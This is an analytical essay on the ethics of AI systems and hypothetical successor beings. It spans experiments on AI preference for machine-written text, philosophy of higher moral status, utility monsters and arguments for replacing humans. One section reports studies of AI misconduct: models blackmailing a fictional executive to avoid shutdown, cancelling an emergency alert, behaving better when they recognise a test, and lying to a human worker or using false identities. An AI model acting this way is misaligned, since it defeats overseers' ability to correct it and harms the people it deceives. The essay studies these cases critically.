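The comparison with people matters because machine-written text might be better, in which case human judges should favour it too. They did favour GPT-4's text about papers and films. Laurito and colleagues therefore count only the models' preference beyond the human rate as bias. By that measure, the bias is very large for products, moderate for papers and small or absent for films. They acknowledge that six human judges per type of item is a weak baseline. A larger group might shift the smaller gaps considerably, but its preferences would have to be very different from the first group's to close the gap of 53 percentage points for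 products.

Poor human writing is not an obvious explanation either. In *Reply to Yu et al* (2025), Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues note that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that academics put a lot of effort into abstracts.

It is less clear whether this is bias against humans. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that nobody told the models who wrote each text, so they may have responded to style rather than the author's identity. This seems right, and a later analysis makes it more plausible. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 valid choices from the experiments to test whether each model favoured its own writing over that of the other four. After adjusting for the general appeal of each writer's text and each chooser's general liking for machine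 prose, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points. Shuffling the labels that matched choosers to writers produced an advantage at least that large 14% of the time, so the result could easily be chance.

The test would very probably have detected a five-point advantage, but not one of two or three points. The main result still held, with every model choosing GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Models seem to write and prefer the same kind of text, and there is no sign that they do so out of loyalty to their own kind.

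The order of the options also had a large effect. Żatuchin found that in a typical run, order alone decided about 40% of the items. Showing each pair in both orders stops this from favouring either writer, but it can hide a preference. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that takes the first option 80% of the time regardless of who wrote it, and picks the machine-written text in 90% of the remaining cases. Overall, it would pick the machine-written text only 58% of the time.

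A seller who loses a sale because her description sounds human is neglected rather than used. This can happen without hostility, because the system doesn't depend on her and just sends the customer elsewhere. Laurito and colleagues expect that people might have to pay for AI writing help to be considered fairly, and that AI agents trading for themselves might come to deal mostly with one another. People could gradually lose their place in the economy this way, as horses did. The experiments don't show that this is happening, because real buyers also look at prices, reviews and past dealings.

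### Blackmail and a locked server room

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published "Agentic Misalignment", a study of what 16 models from several developers would do if harming someone helped them reach a goal. In the best-known scenario, a model manages email for an invented company and has the goal of serving American industry. It reads that an executive called Kyle will shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair.

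In a simulated test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail a fictional company executive in 96% of runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. A threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans was enough on its own to cause harmful behaviour in some models. When the researchers removed both, the blackmail stopped. Telling the models not to behave this way reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

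The plan is to threaten Kyle, a fictional person, so that he uses his power to cancel the shutdown. By Onora O'Neill's test, this uses him merely as a means, because he cannot avoid the threat by refusing to take part.

In another scenario, the executive is trapped in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen will kill him, and the model can cancel the automatic call for help, a power meant for false alarms. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. Cancelling the call is worse than blackmail, but it removes the executive rather than using him, since the plan requires only his absence.

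The researchers called this second scenario extremely contrived. The first is contrived too, because they had put the affair and the shutdown together in a small inbox and closed off most of the harmless ways to avoid the shutdown. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might blackmail Kyle because that is how such a story continues. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being evaluated. This counts against the idea that it was only continuing an obvious fiction, though what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its behaviour. Anthropic said it knew of no such blackmail in real use.

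Later models have done better. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) found that the model almost never misbehaved in such scenarios, but that it often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with these remarks, some of the misbehaviour returned, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising tests. The scenario is also now famous, and developers can train against it, so a low rate of misbehaviour is weaker evidence of how a model would act in situations nobody has thought of.

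### Encounters with real people

In a test of GPT-4 that OpenAI described in 2023, outside testers examined whether the model could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out machines, by hiring a real person through the odd-job site TaskRabbit. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a visual impairment. A human tester operated the website for the model, so it did not hire him on its own.

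Hiring a worker to solve a puzzle is ordinary use, like hiring a plumber. The lie changes that, because the worker didn't know he was helping a machine past a barrier meant to block machines, and so could not consent to it. The harm to him was slight, but by O'Neill's test he was used merely as a means.

There seem to be no reliable figures on how often AI agents hire people for physical tasks. A website called RentAHuman opened in early 2026 to let agents do this, but the number of people who sign up does not show how many jobs were done, and some jobs posted by agents may have been their owners' idea. Good data would show how much current systems need people for physical work, but would not by themselves show mistreatment. A worker who knows the terms and can refuse them is, like a taxi driver, not being used merely as a means in Kant's sense.

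The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026 that an AI agent in one of its security tests had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. The attempt was still disrespectful, because the agent was trying to use him as a means to its goal, and the false identities would have kept him from knowing what he was agreeing to.

According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted on the programmer Willison's weblog, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If it took the maintainer for part of an exercise, or has no attitudes at all, it did not regard him as a tool and so did not treat him merely as a means in Derek Parfit's sense. Under O'Neill's test, the model's beliefs and attitudes make no difference, because using a false identity removes the possibility of consent.

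Both accounts assume an agent with a purpose, so a falling rock can injure a man but cannot use him. Current systems seem to fall between the rock and such an agent. They select steps that lead to a goal, and some of those steps involve people, but it is unclear whether the systems understand what a person is. Predicting harm depends on how they select steps, but understanding matters a great deal for assigning blame. If a system lacks that understanding, the blame belongs to the people who built it or set it to work.

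### Saying, acting in a test and acting in use

Researchers can easily ask a model about its values thousands of times, but the answers show what it says when nothing is at stake. To see whether stated preferences carry over to other answers, Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows a real connection between two kinds of verbal answer, but not between what models say and what they do.

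In staged scenarios, where a model has to act, for example by sending an email or cancelling an alarm, it can behave much worse than its answers to direct questions would suggest. A model that would condemn blackmail when asked about it may still write the threatening message. The 96% rate in Anthropic's scenario shows that the model was capable of blackmail and that safety training had not removed the behaviour, but such rates depend on the staging, and this one does not estimate how often an office assistant will blackmail anyone. The choices between products and papers are closer to tasks people already give these systems, so those results are easier to apply, but the stakes for any one person are much lower.

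How AI systems behave in real use would be the best evidence, because the people are real and nobody has arranged the situation to produce a result. It is also the hardest to interpret, because only striking incidents get reported, and a list of them cannot show how often they happen. AISI's case was partly a test and partly real use, since the agents being tested could reach the live internet. Because AISI ran the test, it could also count the runs in which nothing went wrong. Agents took unsanctioned action online in 10 of 122 runs, and one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 actions.

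## Whether more capable beings would have a higher moral status than humans

Suppose visitors from another planet land tonight with enough power to put everyone on Earth to work. A woman in Lima wakes the next morning with the same memories, the same plans for her daughter and the same capacity to feel pain. If capacities like these give her moral status, the visitors' power to use her does not reduce it.

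The inference is more plausible if moral claims come from bargaining, as contractarians hold. Visitors strong enough to take whatever the woman had would then owe her nothing, though she would keep her claims against other humans.

But besides being stronger, the visitors might have far more self-awareness and foresight than she has, and be far better at acting on moral reasons. Many people think such differences put humans above animals, so they need to explain why the same differences would not put the visitors above humans.

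### The consistency argument

Written out, the challenge runs as follows:

1. Humans may use animals in ways in which they may not use one another.
2. They may do so because their mental capacities are much greater than those of animals.
3. A successor's mental capacities could be much greater than those of humans.
4. So successors could be entitled to use humans in ways in which they may not use one another.

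Most people who eat meat or take medicines tested on animals accept premise 1, at least in practice. Premise 2 is also a common belief. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* cites evidence that people tend to give a being a higher moral status the more cognitively capable they think it is, and often rank animals in the same way. This evidence doesn't show that they are right. But anyone who defends eating pigs on the grounds that people are cleverer has to explain why a successor could not defend its treatment of humans in the same way.

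Premise 2 is ambiguous, though. It could mean that humans may use animals because the gap between them is so wide, or because humans have reached a level that animals have not. A fairground ride with a minimum height turns shorter children away, but the tallest adult in the queue has no better claim to a seat than a child who only just meets the minimum. If capacities work the same way, the conclusion doesn't follow.

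In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described a common attitude as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It allows people to sacrifice an animal whenever others gain more than the animal loses, but never to sacrifice a person for someone else's benefit. He then asked whether beings from another galaxy might rank above humans as humans are usually thought to rank above animals. If so, there could be three levels of moral status. Beings at the top could not be sacrificed for anyone, those in the middle could be sacrificed only for beings above them, and those at the bottom could be sacrificed for beings above them or for each other. Nozick suggested that humans might be in the middle.

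If humans were in the middle of a hierarchy of moral status, they could not tell as long as they never met a higher being. They would be the highest beings in every situation they had to think about, so it would seem to them that nobody could be entitled to sacrifice them. The strong conviction that humans are inviolable is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because people formed it without having met any higher beings.

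Nozick also imagined aliens who pass through every stage of moral development known to human psychologists and then through fourteen more. The aliens say they can see from the later stages that they may sacrifice humans for the aliens' own good, but that humans are too primitive to follow the reasoning. Nozick pointed out that later stages are not always better, since senility also comes only after the earlier parts of life. He did not say whether humans should believe the aliens.

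There are three main ways to avoid the conclusion. The first is to read premise 2 as a claim about a threshold, as in the fairground case. Most of the debate has been about whether this reading works.

Another response is that humans may favour one another because they share a species or have special relationships, whatever their capacities. This would explain why people protect infants and adults with severe cognitive impairments, some of whom may be no more capable than a pig. But it would presumably allow successors to favour their own kind too.

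The last option is to reject premise 1 and stop using animals, or at least use them far less. The philosopher David DeGrazia tentatively prefers this. He suggests that all sentient beings have the same moral status, and that humans should often get priority, but only because they have more to lose. If four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that can hold only four, the dog should go overboard, because a dog loses less by dying than a person does. That seems right, but the same reasoning implies that a human should go overboard if the other four passengers are successors who each expect to live for ten thousand happy years.

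### Whether there is a threshold above persons

On the threshold view, every being above a certain level of capacity has the same moral status. This explains why a highly intelligent judge has no higher moral status than her less intelligent neighbour. Neiders (2015), in *Can There Be Post-Persons and What Can We Learn From Considering Their Possibility?*, compares personhood on this view to a driving licence, which gives good and bad drivers the same right to drive.

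Allen Buchanan, the best-known defender of the view in this debate, set it out in a 2009 paper. He thinks the capacity that matters is accountability for reasons, the ability to give others reasons for what one does and to respond to theirs. If a being has this capacity, others should reason with it instead of manipulating it, need a special justification to coerce it, and may hold it responsible for what it does. Buchanan finds it hard to see how having more of the capacity could make a difference as important as these. He therefore doubts that there could be post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons, and thinks enhancement would produce persons with better abilities.

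DeGrazia replied in 2012 with a story set in 2145. Careful genetic modification has produced people who typically speak ten or twelve languages and are impartial whenever morality requires it. They make correct moral judgements as reliably under stress as at leisure, and they give in to temptation so rarely that they think anyone who does has a psychological disorder. They see ordinary people as haphazard moral agents. DeGrazia claimed that they would be about as justified in ranking themselves above ordinary people as ordinary people are in ranking themselves above animals, but he was not sure that either ranking would be justified.

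DeGrazia thought that a well-trained dog is slightly accountable, because its owner can expect it to come when called and not to bite friends of the family. This conflicts with the natural reply that haphazard agents are still accountable, whereas dogs are not accountable at all. If slight accountability isn't enough to give a dog the status of a person, moderate accountability may not be enough to give a human the highest status.

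Buchanan denied that even the cleverest dogs are accountable for reasons. He also argued that DeGrazia faces a dilemma. If more accountability always brings a higher status, there are indefinitely many statuses, and a wise person has a higher status than a foolish one. If there is a second threshold instead, DeGrazia must explain where it is.

Buchanan seems right about the dog. It has learned not to bite, but nobody can explain to it why biting is wrong. His dilemma is less decisive, because he accepts borderline cases at his own threshold and does not say exactly where it lies. But he can at least say what the threshold depends on, which is whether a being can respond to reasons at all. DeGrazia's people of 2145, by contrast, do the same things as everyone else, only better.

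*Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (Gray 2020) reports another objection to thresholds, from Stan Husi. On the threshold view, a person who loses some rationality can lose their full status, but gaining the same amount changes nothing. Husi finds this asymmetry too implausible to take seriously, but it is common enough elsewhere. If a ladder just reaches a roof, cutting a metre off makes it useless for getting there, while adding a metre makes no difference. The asymmetry makes sense whenever a capacity matters because of something it allows a being to do, and accountability could matter in that way.

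In *The Perils of Post-Persons*, Sparrow (2012) thinks the standard for accountability might rise. What people count as reasoning depends partly on the kind of life they lead and the needs they share. Adults do not treat children as full participants in moral argument, although children can give and follow some reasons. Similarly, creatures that lived for 100,000 years might find that humans could not hold a thought long enough to reason properly. Creatures that communicated through direct links between their brains might struggle to recognise anything humans said as a coherent moral claim.

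That could well happen, and it would be dangerous for humans, but it would not show that they had lost the capacity in question. A visitor who cannot follow an argument in Latvian may be left out of it, but she can still reason. On Buchanan's view, her status depends on what she can do, even if nobody around her can tell that she can do it.

Terrill (2021) makes a more ambitious claim in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*. He argues that people who base moral status on respect for rational capacities are committed in principle to giving post-persons a higher status than humans. If no status is higher than full moral status, then post-persons would have full status and humans only partial status, because human capacities would be rudimentary next to theirs. On this view, denying post-persons their higher status would be like treating a brilliant mathematician as though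 she knew no arithmetic.

Terrill's argument assumes much of what it needs to prove. He defines post-persons as radically enhanced people who have a higher moral status, so if they exist, they outrank humans by definition. But Buchanan asked whether any enhancement, however radical, would produce such a being. The step from "less sophisticated than theirs" to "rudimentary" is also doubtful. The woman in Lima can keep a promise just as well after the visitors land as before. If that ability was enough for full status before they landed, Terrill needs to explain why it no longer is.

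### An argument from rocks, sheep and persons

Nicholas Agar accepts that nobody can describe what would put a being above persons, but he thinks we should expect this. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2013), he points out that someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can write out the main steps of its proof. Likewise, anyone who really understood the reasoning of post-persons could do some of it, however badly, and would then be a post-person too. So if a cognitive capacity confers the higher status, beings without that status could not say what the capacity is.

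Agar nonetheless argues by induction that higher moral statuses probably exist. Many philosophers recognise at least three levels of moral status. Rocks have none, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning, like mathematics, has no obvious upper limit, whereas nobody could know more English than English speakers collectively know. Since there are three levels within the small range of minds that humans know about, Agar thinks it unlikely that there are no further levels in the vast range above.

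This requires what he calls a weak threshold, one beyond which moderate improvements make no difference to status but much larger ones might. A language school can teach students with different levels of Spanish in one intermediate class and still have an advanced class for those who are much better. If personhood is like the intermediate class, all humans can have equal status even if other beings have a higher one.

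Agar calls his argument moderately strong. He compares it with the case for intelligent life on other planets, which extrapolates from one known example, whereas his extrapolates from three. But three levels give only two steps to extrapolate from, and each step adds a new kind of capacity. The step from rocks to sheep adds the ability to feel, and the step from sheep to persons adds the ability to answer for what one does. Neither step comes from having more of an existing capacity. So the pattern gives some reason to think that a new kind of capacity could bring a higher status, but almost none to think that greater intelligence would.

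Michael Hauskeller makes a similar argument in his reply to Agar. He says that talk of moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that people find morally relevant. A rock has no status because it cannot feel or think, so nothing anyone does to it can hurt it. If that is all status is, there is no independent scale of statuses that could have an empty level at the top. To predict a higher status, Agar would first need to identify a capacity that justified treating beings who have it differently.

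Agar thinks humans should accept the sincere judgement of much more intelligent beings about who has which moral status. He compares this to accepting that 0.999... equals 1, which still seems absurd to him but which he believes because mathematicians do.

David Wasserman, another critic, finds this faith in moral enlightenment extreme even for a moral realist. He notes that Michael Smith, the philosopher Agar relies on, pointed only to the agreement that has slowly emerged about matters such as slavery, women's rights and democracy. These examples fit Agar's view poorly, because in each of them people came to accept as equals others they had once thought inferior. Wasserman also doubts that enhanced beings would be likely to conclude in good faith that they outranked humans, since that conclusion, unlike the belief that 0.999... equals 1, would benefit those who held it. They might also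 disagree among themselves, as the people of 2145 do in DeGrazia's story, where some hold that every sentient being counts equally.

### Three routes to superhuman standing

Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes ways a being might come to deserve more moral consideration than a human. The most obvious is to have much more of something that already counts, which might be pleasure for a utilitarian, rational capacity for a Kantian, and friendship, creative play or imaginative thought for others. Schwitzgebel sees a difficulty here, though some will welcome it. People do not usually think that someone with intense joys and miseries deserves more consideration than someone with an even temper, or that a productive worker deserves more than an unproductive one. To respect this equality, each theory probably needs a threshold above which everyone has equal status, and a superhuman being might simply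 be further above it.

He allows two ways a more capable being could still matter more than humans, despite the threshold. It could have so much more of the relevant quality that the difference became one of kind. Or it could have the same formal status as humans while its interests deserved more weight in practice, as when utilitarians give a human priority over a mouse because the human can have richer experiences.

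Utilitarians can argue for a moral status above that of humans in fairly few steps. Some utilitarians say that killing a person is usually worse than killing an animal because a person wants to go on living, whereas many animals have no such desire. Sparrow points out that telepathic beings, or beings that lived for hundreds of centuries, could also have interests that humans lack, and that these could give them a higher status. He is puzzled that anyone should take comfort in Buchanan's defence of a Kantian threshold when so many applied ethicists are utilitarians.

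A second way a being could have a higher moral status than humans is by having a capacity that humans cannot conceive of, as a sea turtle cannot conceive of cryptocurrency. Someone who thinks that moral standing depends on pleasure alone can rule this out. But someone who thinks that moral agency matters too already accepts that more than one capacity counts, and Schwitzgebel sees no clear reason why humans should have every capacity that does. The two steps in Agar's argument support this route better than the first. However, humans would not know what to look for, and a successor could claim to have the capacity even if it didn't.

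The third route arises when it is unclear how many beings to count. Schwitzgebel's fission-fusion monster, which splits and merges at will, is one example. Another is a group of partly overlapping minds with about as much mental activity as several humans. Such a group might deserve roughly as much as several people, or it might be one complex being whose interests weigh more than a single human's. It could be owed more than a human even if no individual mind in it had a higher moral status.

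Gray argues that radical enhancement would instead lower people's moral status below that of ordinary humans. He thinks moral status should depend on vulnerability, and that radically enhanced people would be less vulnerable because they could control their own mental states. Researchers can already use light to switch modified neurons on and off in mice. With optical fibres throughout the brain and a computer to control them, people might use this technique to choose a calm or cheerful mood and reduce their pain.

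He is right that a person in agony needs help more urgently than one who can turn the agony off. But this may only be because the same injury harms the first person more. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and murdering them is no less wrong.

### What a higher status would permit

Jeff McMahan, who calls post-persons supra-persons, approaches the question of what they could do to humans they outranked by asking how hard it is to justify sacrificing someone. Few people think that killing an innocent person is wrong however much is at stake. According to Agar, McMahan's approach would allow people to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant to stop a reactor from destroying a town. Inviolability, or protection against being sacrificed, then comes in degrees. Suppose, to use an invented number, that saving a thousand human lives would justify killing one innocent human but not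 one innocent supra-person. The supra-person would then have the higher status.

This alone might harm humans very little, because such emergencies are rare. Agar is more worried about "supreme opportunities", where a sacrifice would bring a great benefit rather than prevent a disaster. Doctors are not allowed to perform lethal experiments on unwilling people, however many diseases the results might cure, but they do perform them on rhesus monkeys. If post-persons had their own diseases, humans could be ideal subjects for their experiments, since post-persons would have developed from humans.

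Whether post-persons could permissibly experiment on humans depends on why doctors may not do so now. It might be because humans can reason about what to do, which would still be true after post-persons arrived. Or it might be because no being has a higher moral status than humans, which would no longer be true. Agar prefers the second explanation because beings of higher status seem entitled to use those of lower status in other cases. He says that people may feed carrots to rabbits and may experiment on monkeys to benefit humans.

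These examples fit the first explanation just as well. A carrot cannot be harmed, so it is permissible to feed it to a rabbit whatever the rabbit's status. A defender of the threshold view can say that people may experiment on monkeys because monkeys lack the capacity that protects humans, and would lack it even if no humans existed. Anyone who thinks the experiments on monkeys are wrong can reject Agar's evidence altogether.

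Even without a difference in moral status, humans could lose important rights. Buchanan, as summarised by Gray, compares humans to people who can only play Go Fish and enhanced beings to bridge players. The bridge players may leave the others out of their game because the others cannot play it. For the same reason, enhanced beings might set up forms of cooperation that humans could not join, and act paternalistically towards them.

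Politics is the most worrying case. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, notes that adults are usually thought entitled to run democracies that exclude children and are too complicated for some cognitively disabled people to take part in. Beings capable of much more sophisticated politics might likewise be entitled to exclude ordinary adults. He describes this as an unusual kind of harm. Humans would be excluded, and the range of things that others could permissibly do to them would also grow.

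In a 2013 paper, Thomas Douglas called the protection at issue "immunity to permissible harm". Buchanan had questioned both whether enhancement could create beings of higher status and whether their existence would harm everyone else. Douglas argued that this response fails, and suggested instead that even if ordinary humans became less immune, the overall distribution of immunity need not get worse.

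Suppose, for example, that ten people each have 5 units of immunity on an invented scale. Five become post-persons with 8 units each, and the other five fall to 4. The total rises from 50 to 60, but the five who were not enhanced have each lost a unit, and anyone who cares about equality or about the worst off will prefer the original distribution. Terrill adds that people who accept a hierarchy of status already accept unequal immunity, since they think animals have much less of it than humans. He suggests strengthening the protection of all sentient beings now, so that humans would be better protected if they ever found that they had only partial status.

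### Whether it would be wrong to create such beings

Agar concludes that people should not create post-persons. He assumes that post-persons would never abuse their power, so humans could not complain about any sacrifice that post-persons imposed. They could complain only about the earlier decision to create beings entitled to impose it. Agar regards post-persons as extremely needy, because their needs would take precedence over everyone else's, and nobody has a duty to create beings with such needs. He compares the risk with climate change, where a moderate chance of very bad results is enough reason to hold back.

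He also doesn't expect humans to get much in return. Monkeys have suffered in research on Parkinson's disease, but doctors would not give a monkey an expensive new treatment until they had treated every human patient. Humans could likewise expect treatment only after all the more capable beings had received it.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, argues that this comparison is flawed because monkeys are badly off in a world where people often mistreat them, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. The right comparison is with a world in which people had always treated animals as morality requires. Animals would not obviously be worse off there than in a world without people. Whether they would be depends on how much compensation morality requires for the harms that people would still be allowed to cause.

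Douglas also argues that the harm to humans could be outweighed. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add persons to a world that has every present species of sentient animal but no persons. Adding them would make life worse for the animals, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. It is far from clear that the observer should refuse. Existing humans who became post-persons would also benefit, provided they remained the same individuals.

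Persson (2013), in *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?*, also grants that a higher status is possible and disputes only the claim that its consequences would be so bad. The suspicion of bias has some force, because if post-persons mattered more than humans, the good in their lives should presumably matter more too, yet Agar considers mainly what humans would lose. Agar could answer that nobody loses anything if post-persons never exist, while the humans who would be sacrificed already exist. Whether that answer works depends on whether it is a loss when good lives never begin, which is a question for population ethics.

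Hauskeller rejects both of Agar's claims, and thinks it would not be wrong to create post-persons even if they had a higher status. Wasserman questions whether the burden of meeting someone's needs makes it wrong to create them. Parents knowingly have children whose needs will come before many of their own, and people don't usually blame them for it. But parents mostly bear that burden themselves, whereas people who created post-persons would impose it on everyone.

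A more hopeful reply is that morally better beings would treat humans better. Crutchfield, in *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, expects beings with greatly improved moral capacities to resemble the best people who have ever lived. One of his examples is Leopold Socha, a Polish sewer inspector and former thief who hid Jews from the Nazis in the sewers of Lvov and risked his life to bring them food and medicine. Crutchfield argues that humans should want more moral exemplars because they put other people's interests ahead of their own. Buchanan similarly thought that humans might gain more than they lost by giving up the highest moral status if the beings who took it were enlightened enough.

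This applies only to beings whose moral capacities have improved along with their intelligence, and may not hold even for them. Socha risked his life for people he came to regard as his responsibility. Someone equally brave and generous might still eat pork because he thinks a pig's interests don't count for much. If post-persons thought the same about human interests, their generosity to one another would not benefit humans.

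Sparrow thinks the most important question is whether post-persons would be likely to sacrifice humans, rather than whether they would be entitled to. People abuse animals on an enormous scale, although few would deny that an animal's suffering has some moral weight. They also exploit some primates that have as good a claim to be persons as many humans do. Sparrow suspects that people partly define what is human by contrast with animals they are allowed to mistreat. If so, other beings could mistreat humans without having a higher moral status.

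### Utility monsters and equal status

Equal status would not guarantee humans much either. On DeGrazia's preferred view, every sentient being has the same status, but beings with more or stronger interests can still be owed more. Thomas Douglas has pointed out that enhanced beings would probably have both more interests and stronger ones. A hospital might then be right to deny a human basic treatment to give an enhanced patient a sophisticated one. He also warned against choosing a theory of moral status because it is good for humans, since wanting a theory to be true is no evidence that it is.

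Nozick's utility monster, the extreme case, gains far more from any sacrifice than its victims lose, and it never has enough. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone to give it everything, including their lives, which Nozick took as an objection to the theory. Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that nobody can really imagine such a being, since its life would have to be millions of times as worth living as anyone else's. If he was right, people's horror at the monster is not a reliable guide to what they should do if one existed.

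In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom suggest that conscious computer programs might run much faster than a brain, cost much less to keep alive, feel more intense pleasure and copy themselves in minutes. Together they could get far more well-being than humans do from the same electricity and materials. Shulman and Bostrom call such beings super-beneficiaries and distinguish them from super-patients, whose moral status is higher than a human's. If a human and a successor have exactly the same headache and the successor's matters more, the successor is a super-patient. If the headaches matter equally but the same aspirin would bring the successor ten times as much relief, it is a super-beneficiary.

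Suppose that one human and one successor have to share 101 units of resources. With *h* units the human has a well-being of √*h*, and with *s* units the successor has a well-being of 10√*s*. Each extra unit adds less than the one before for both of them, but the successor gets ten times as much from any given share. They have equal status, so a unit of well-being counts the same whoever has it. The sum √*h* + 10√*s* is greatest when moving a little from one to the other would no longer help, which happens when *s* is 100 times *h*. Other rules give very different results:

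| Rule | Human's share | Successor's share | Human's well-being | Successor's well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total well-being | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Equal shares | 50.5 | 50.5 | 7.1 | 71.1 | 78.2 |
| Equal well-being | 100 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

All three rules are compatible with equal status. The human gets 1 unit under one of them and 100 under another, so it matters much more to her which rule the successor follows than whether it regards her as an equal. Higher status could produce the same division as greater efficiency. If the successor got no more out of resources than she did, but its well-being counted for ten times as much as hers, the best division would again be 100 units to 1.

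A compromise that gives every human and every successor an equal share would protect humans only while successors are few. If there were eight billion humans and eight trillion digital minds, humans would together get about a thousandth of the world and, under a rule of one person, one vote, about a thousandth of the votes.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a compromise could still suit nearly everyone. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of all resources and humans received the remaining 0.01%, total well-being would be almost as high as if the super-beneficiaries received everything. If the super-beneficiaries had also made the world 100,000 times richer, humans' share would be ten times the world's total wealth today. But a successor that cared only about total well-being, and whose gains from extra resources never diminished, would still have a reason to take the last 0.01%.

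## Whether a world of successors in place of humans would be better

Someone who believed that successors would commit a monstrous crime by taking everything humans had would still have to decide whether the world would be better afterwards.

In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argued that it could be much better, and that humanity should therefore arrange its own extinction. His argument has five premises:

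1. People will be able to build artificial minds that match human ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out what makes human lives worse, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. The same land, energy and materials would produce more well-being if they supported such beings than if they supported humans.
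4. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, without great cost to the people then alive.
5. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.

Shiller calls premise 5 the Future Beneficence Principle. Under his proposal, people would have artificial children instead of natural ones, or each human generation would be much smaller than the last. This would involve no killing or force. He allows that people may have a right to natural children, and claims only that replacement would be the good and decent thing for the species to do.

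He defends premise 5 by starting from most people's belief that it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. We can usually distinguish making someone worse off from failing to make them better off, but not when a choice determines who will exist, because then nobody's life gets better or worse. The chooser only picks between a population with better lives and another with worse ones, so a rule against picking the worse lives is already a rule in favour of picking the better ones.

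Premise 4 is more doubtful. Many people badly want children and grandchildren. If they would find being the last humans a serious loss, premise 5 does not apply, because it covers only improvements that require little sacrifice. Shiller answers that the last humans would have one another and their artificial descendants for company. He could add that the loss would fall on a few generations, while the benefits might continue for millions of years.

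An alternative to replacing humans is to improve them. Shiller expects this to be harder than building good lives from scratch, because nobody designed human bodies for repair, and he points out that even a perfected human would need a lot of food and space. His argument needs premise 3 because, if there were room for everyone, his other premises would support creating happy artificial beings but would give no reason to do without humans.

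### Pigs, mice and people

An older argument about meat has much the same structure. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", since farmers would breed no pigs if nobody ate them. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument. It implies that killing a happy animal is no loss overall if an equally happy one takes its place. Anyone who cares only about total happiness must accept this in principle. On that view animals are like cups, and breaking one doesn't matter if its contents can be poured into another without spilling. Singer warns against taking the comparison too seriously because pleasure, unlike a liquid, cannot exist outside a conscious being.

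He also points out that the argument has a conclusion meat eaters may not like. If it is good to create happy lives, the planet should presumably hold as many as it can, and it could hold far more small animals than people. Nearly all humans should therefore be replaced by something like happy mice. Shiller's argument is similar, except that his successors would not only need fewer resources than humans but also have better lives.

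Singer tried to exempt beings that want to go on living from replaceability, because he thought that the birth of another happy person does not make up for frustrating that desire. He compared an unsatisfied desire to a debt, which is only cancelled when the desire is satisfied. On this view, there is no gain in creating a desire just to satisfy it, much as people don't make themselves thirsty just because they have plenty of water. A new person's satisfied desires would therefore not make up for the frustrated desires of the person who died.

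But everyone has some desires they never satisfy, so on this "debit view" alone it would have been better if nobody had been born. To avoid that conclusion, Singer added a kind of value that does not depend on preferences, and suggested that love, knowledge and happiness might have it. Jeff McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that this addition undoes the exemption. If enough of this value can outweigh a new person's frustrated desires, enough of it can also outweigh an existing person's desire to live. Singer could give desires absolute priority, but then it would be wrong to have children.

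In a reply to commentators published by the National Humanities Center (2011), Singer made the more limited claim that creating an equally good life does not make up for killing someone. He accepted that creating a much better life might sometimes justify the killing, and under premise 2 the successors' lives would be much better. His exemption also would not rule out the gentler replacement that Shiller proposes, because people who are never born have no desire to go on living.

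### Three worlds

Population ethics supplies more exact ways to compare such outcomes. Suppose that a well-being of 0 is a life neither good nor bad for the one who lives it, and consider three worlds with invented numbers:

| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 billion at 50 | None | 8 billion at 50 |
| Successors | None | 100 billion at 80 | 95 billion at 80 |
| Total well-being (billions) | 400 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
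| Average well-being | 50 | 80 | 77.7 |
| Total above a critical level of 40 (billions) | 80 | 4,000 | 3,880 |

In world B, successors replace humans, and in world C, they coexist with them. Let *N* be the number of individuals in a world and *Q* their average well-being. *Population axiology* (Greaves, 2017) gives a formula for the value of a world on each of the main views. The value is *N* × *Q* on the total view and *Q* on the average view. On a critical-level view it is *N* × (*Q* − α), so adding someone improves the world only if their well-being is above the critical level α.

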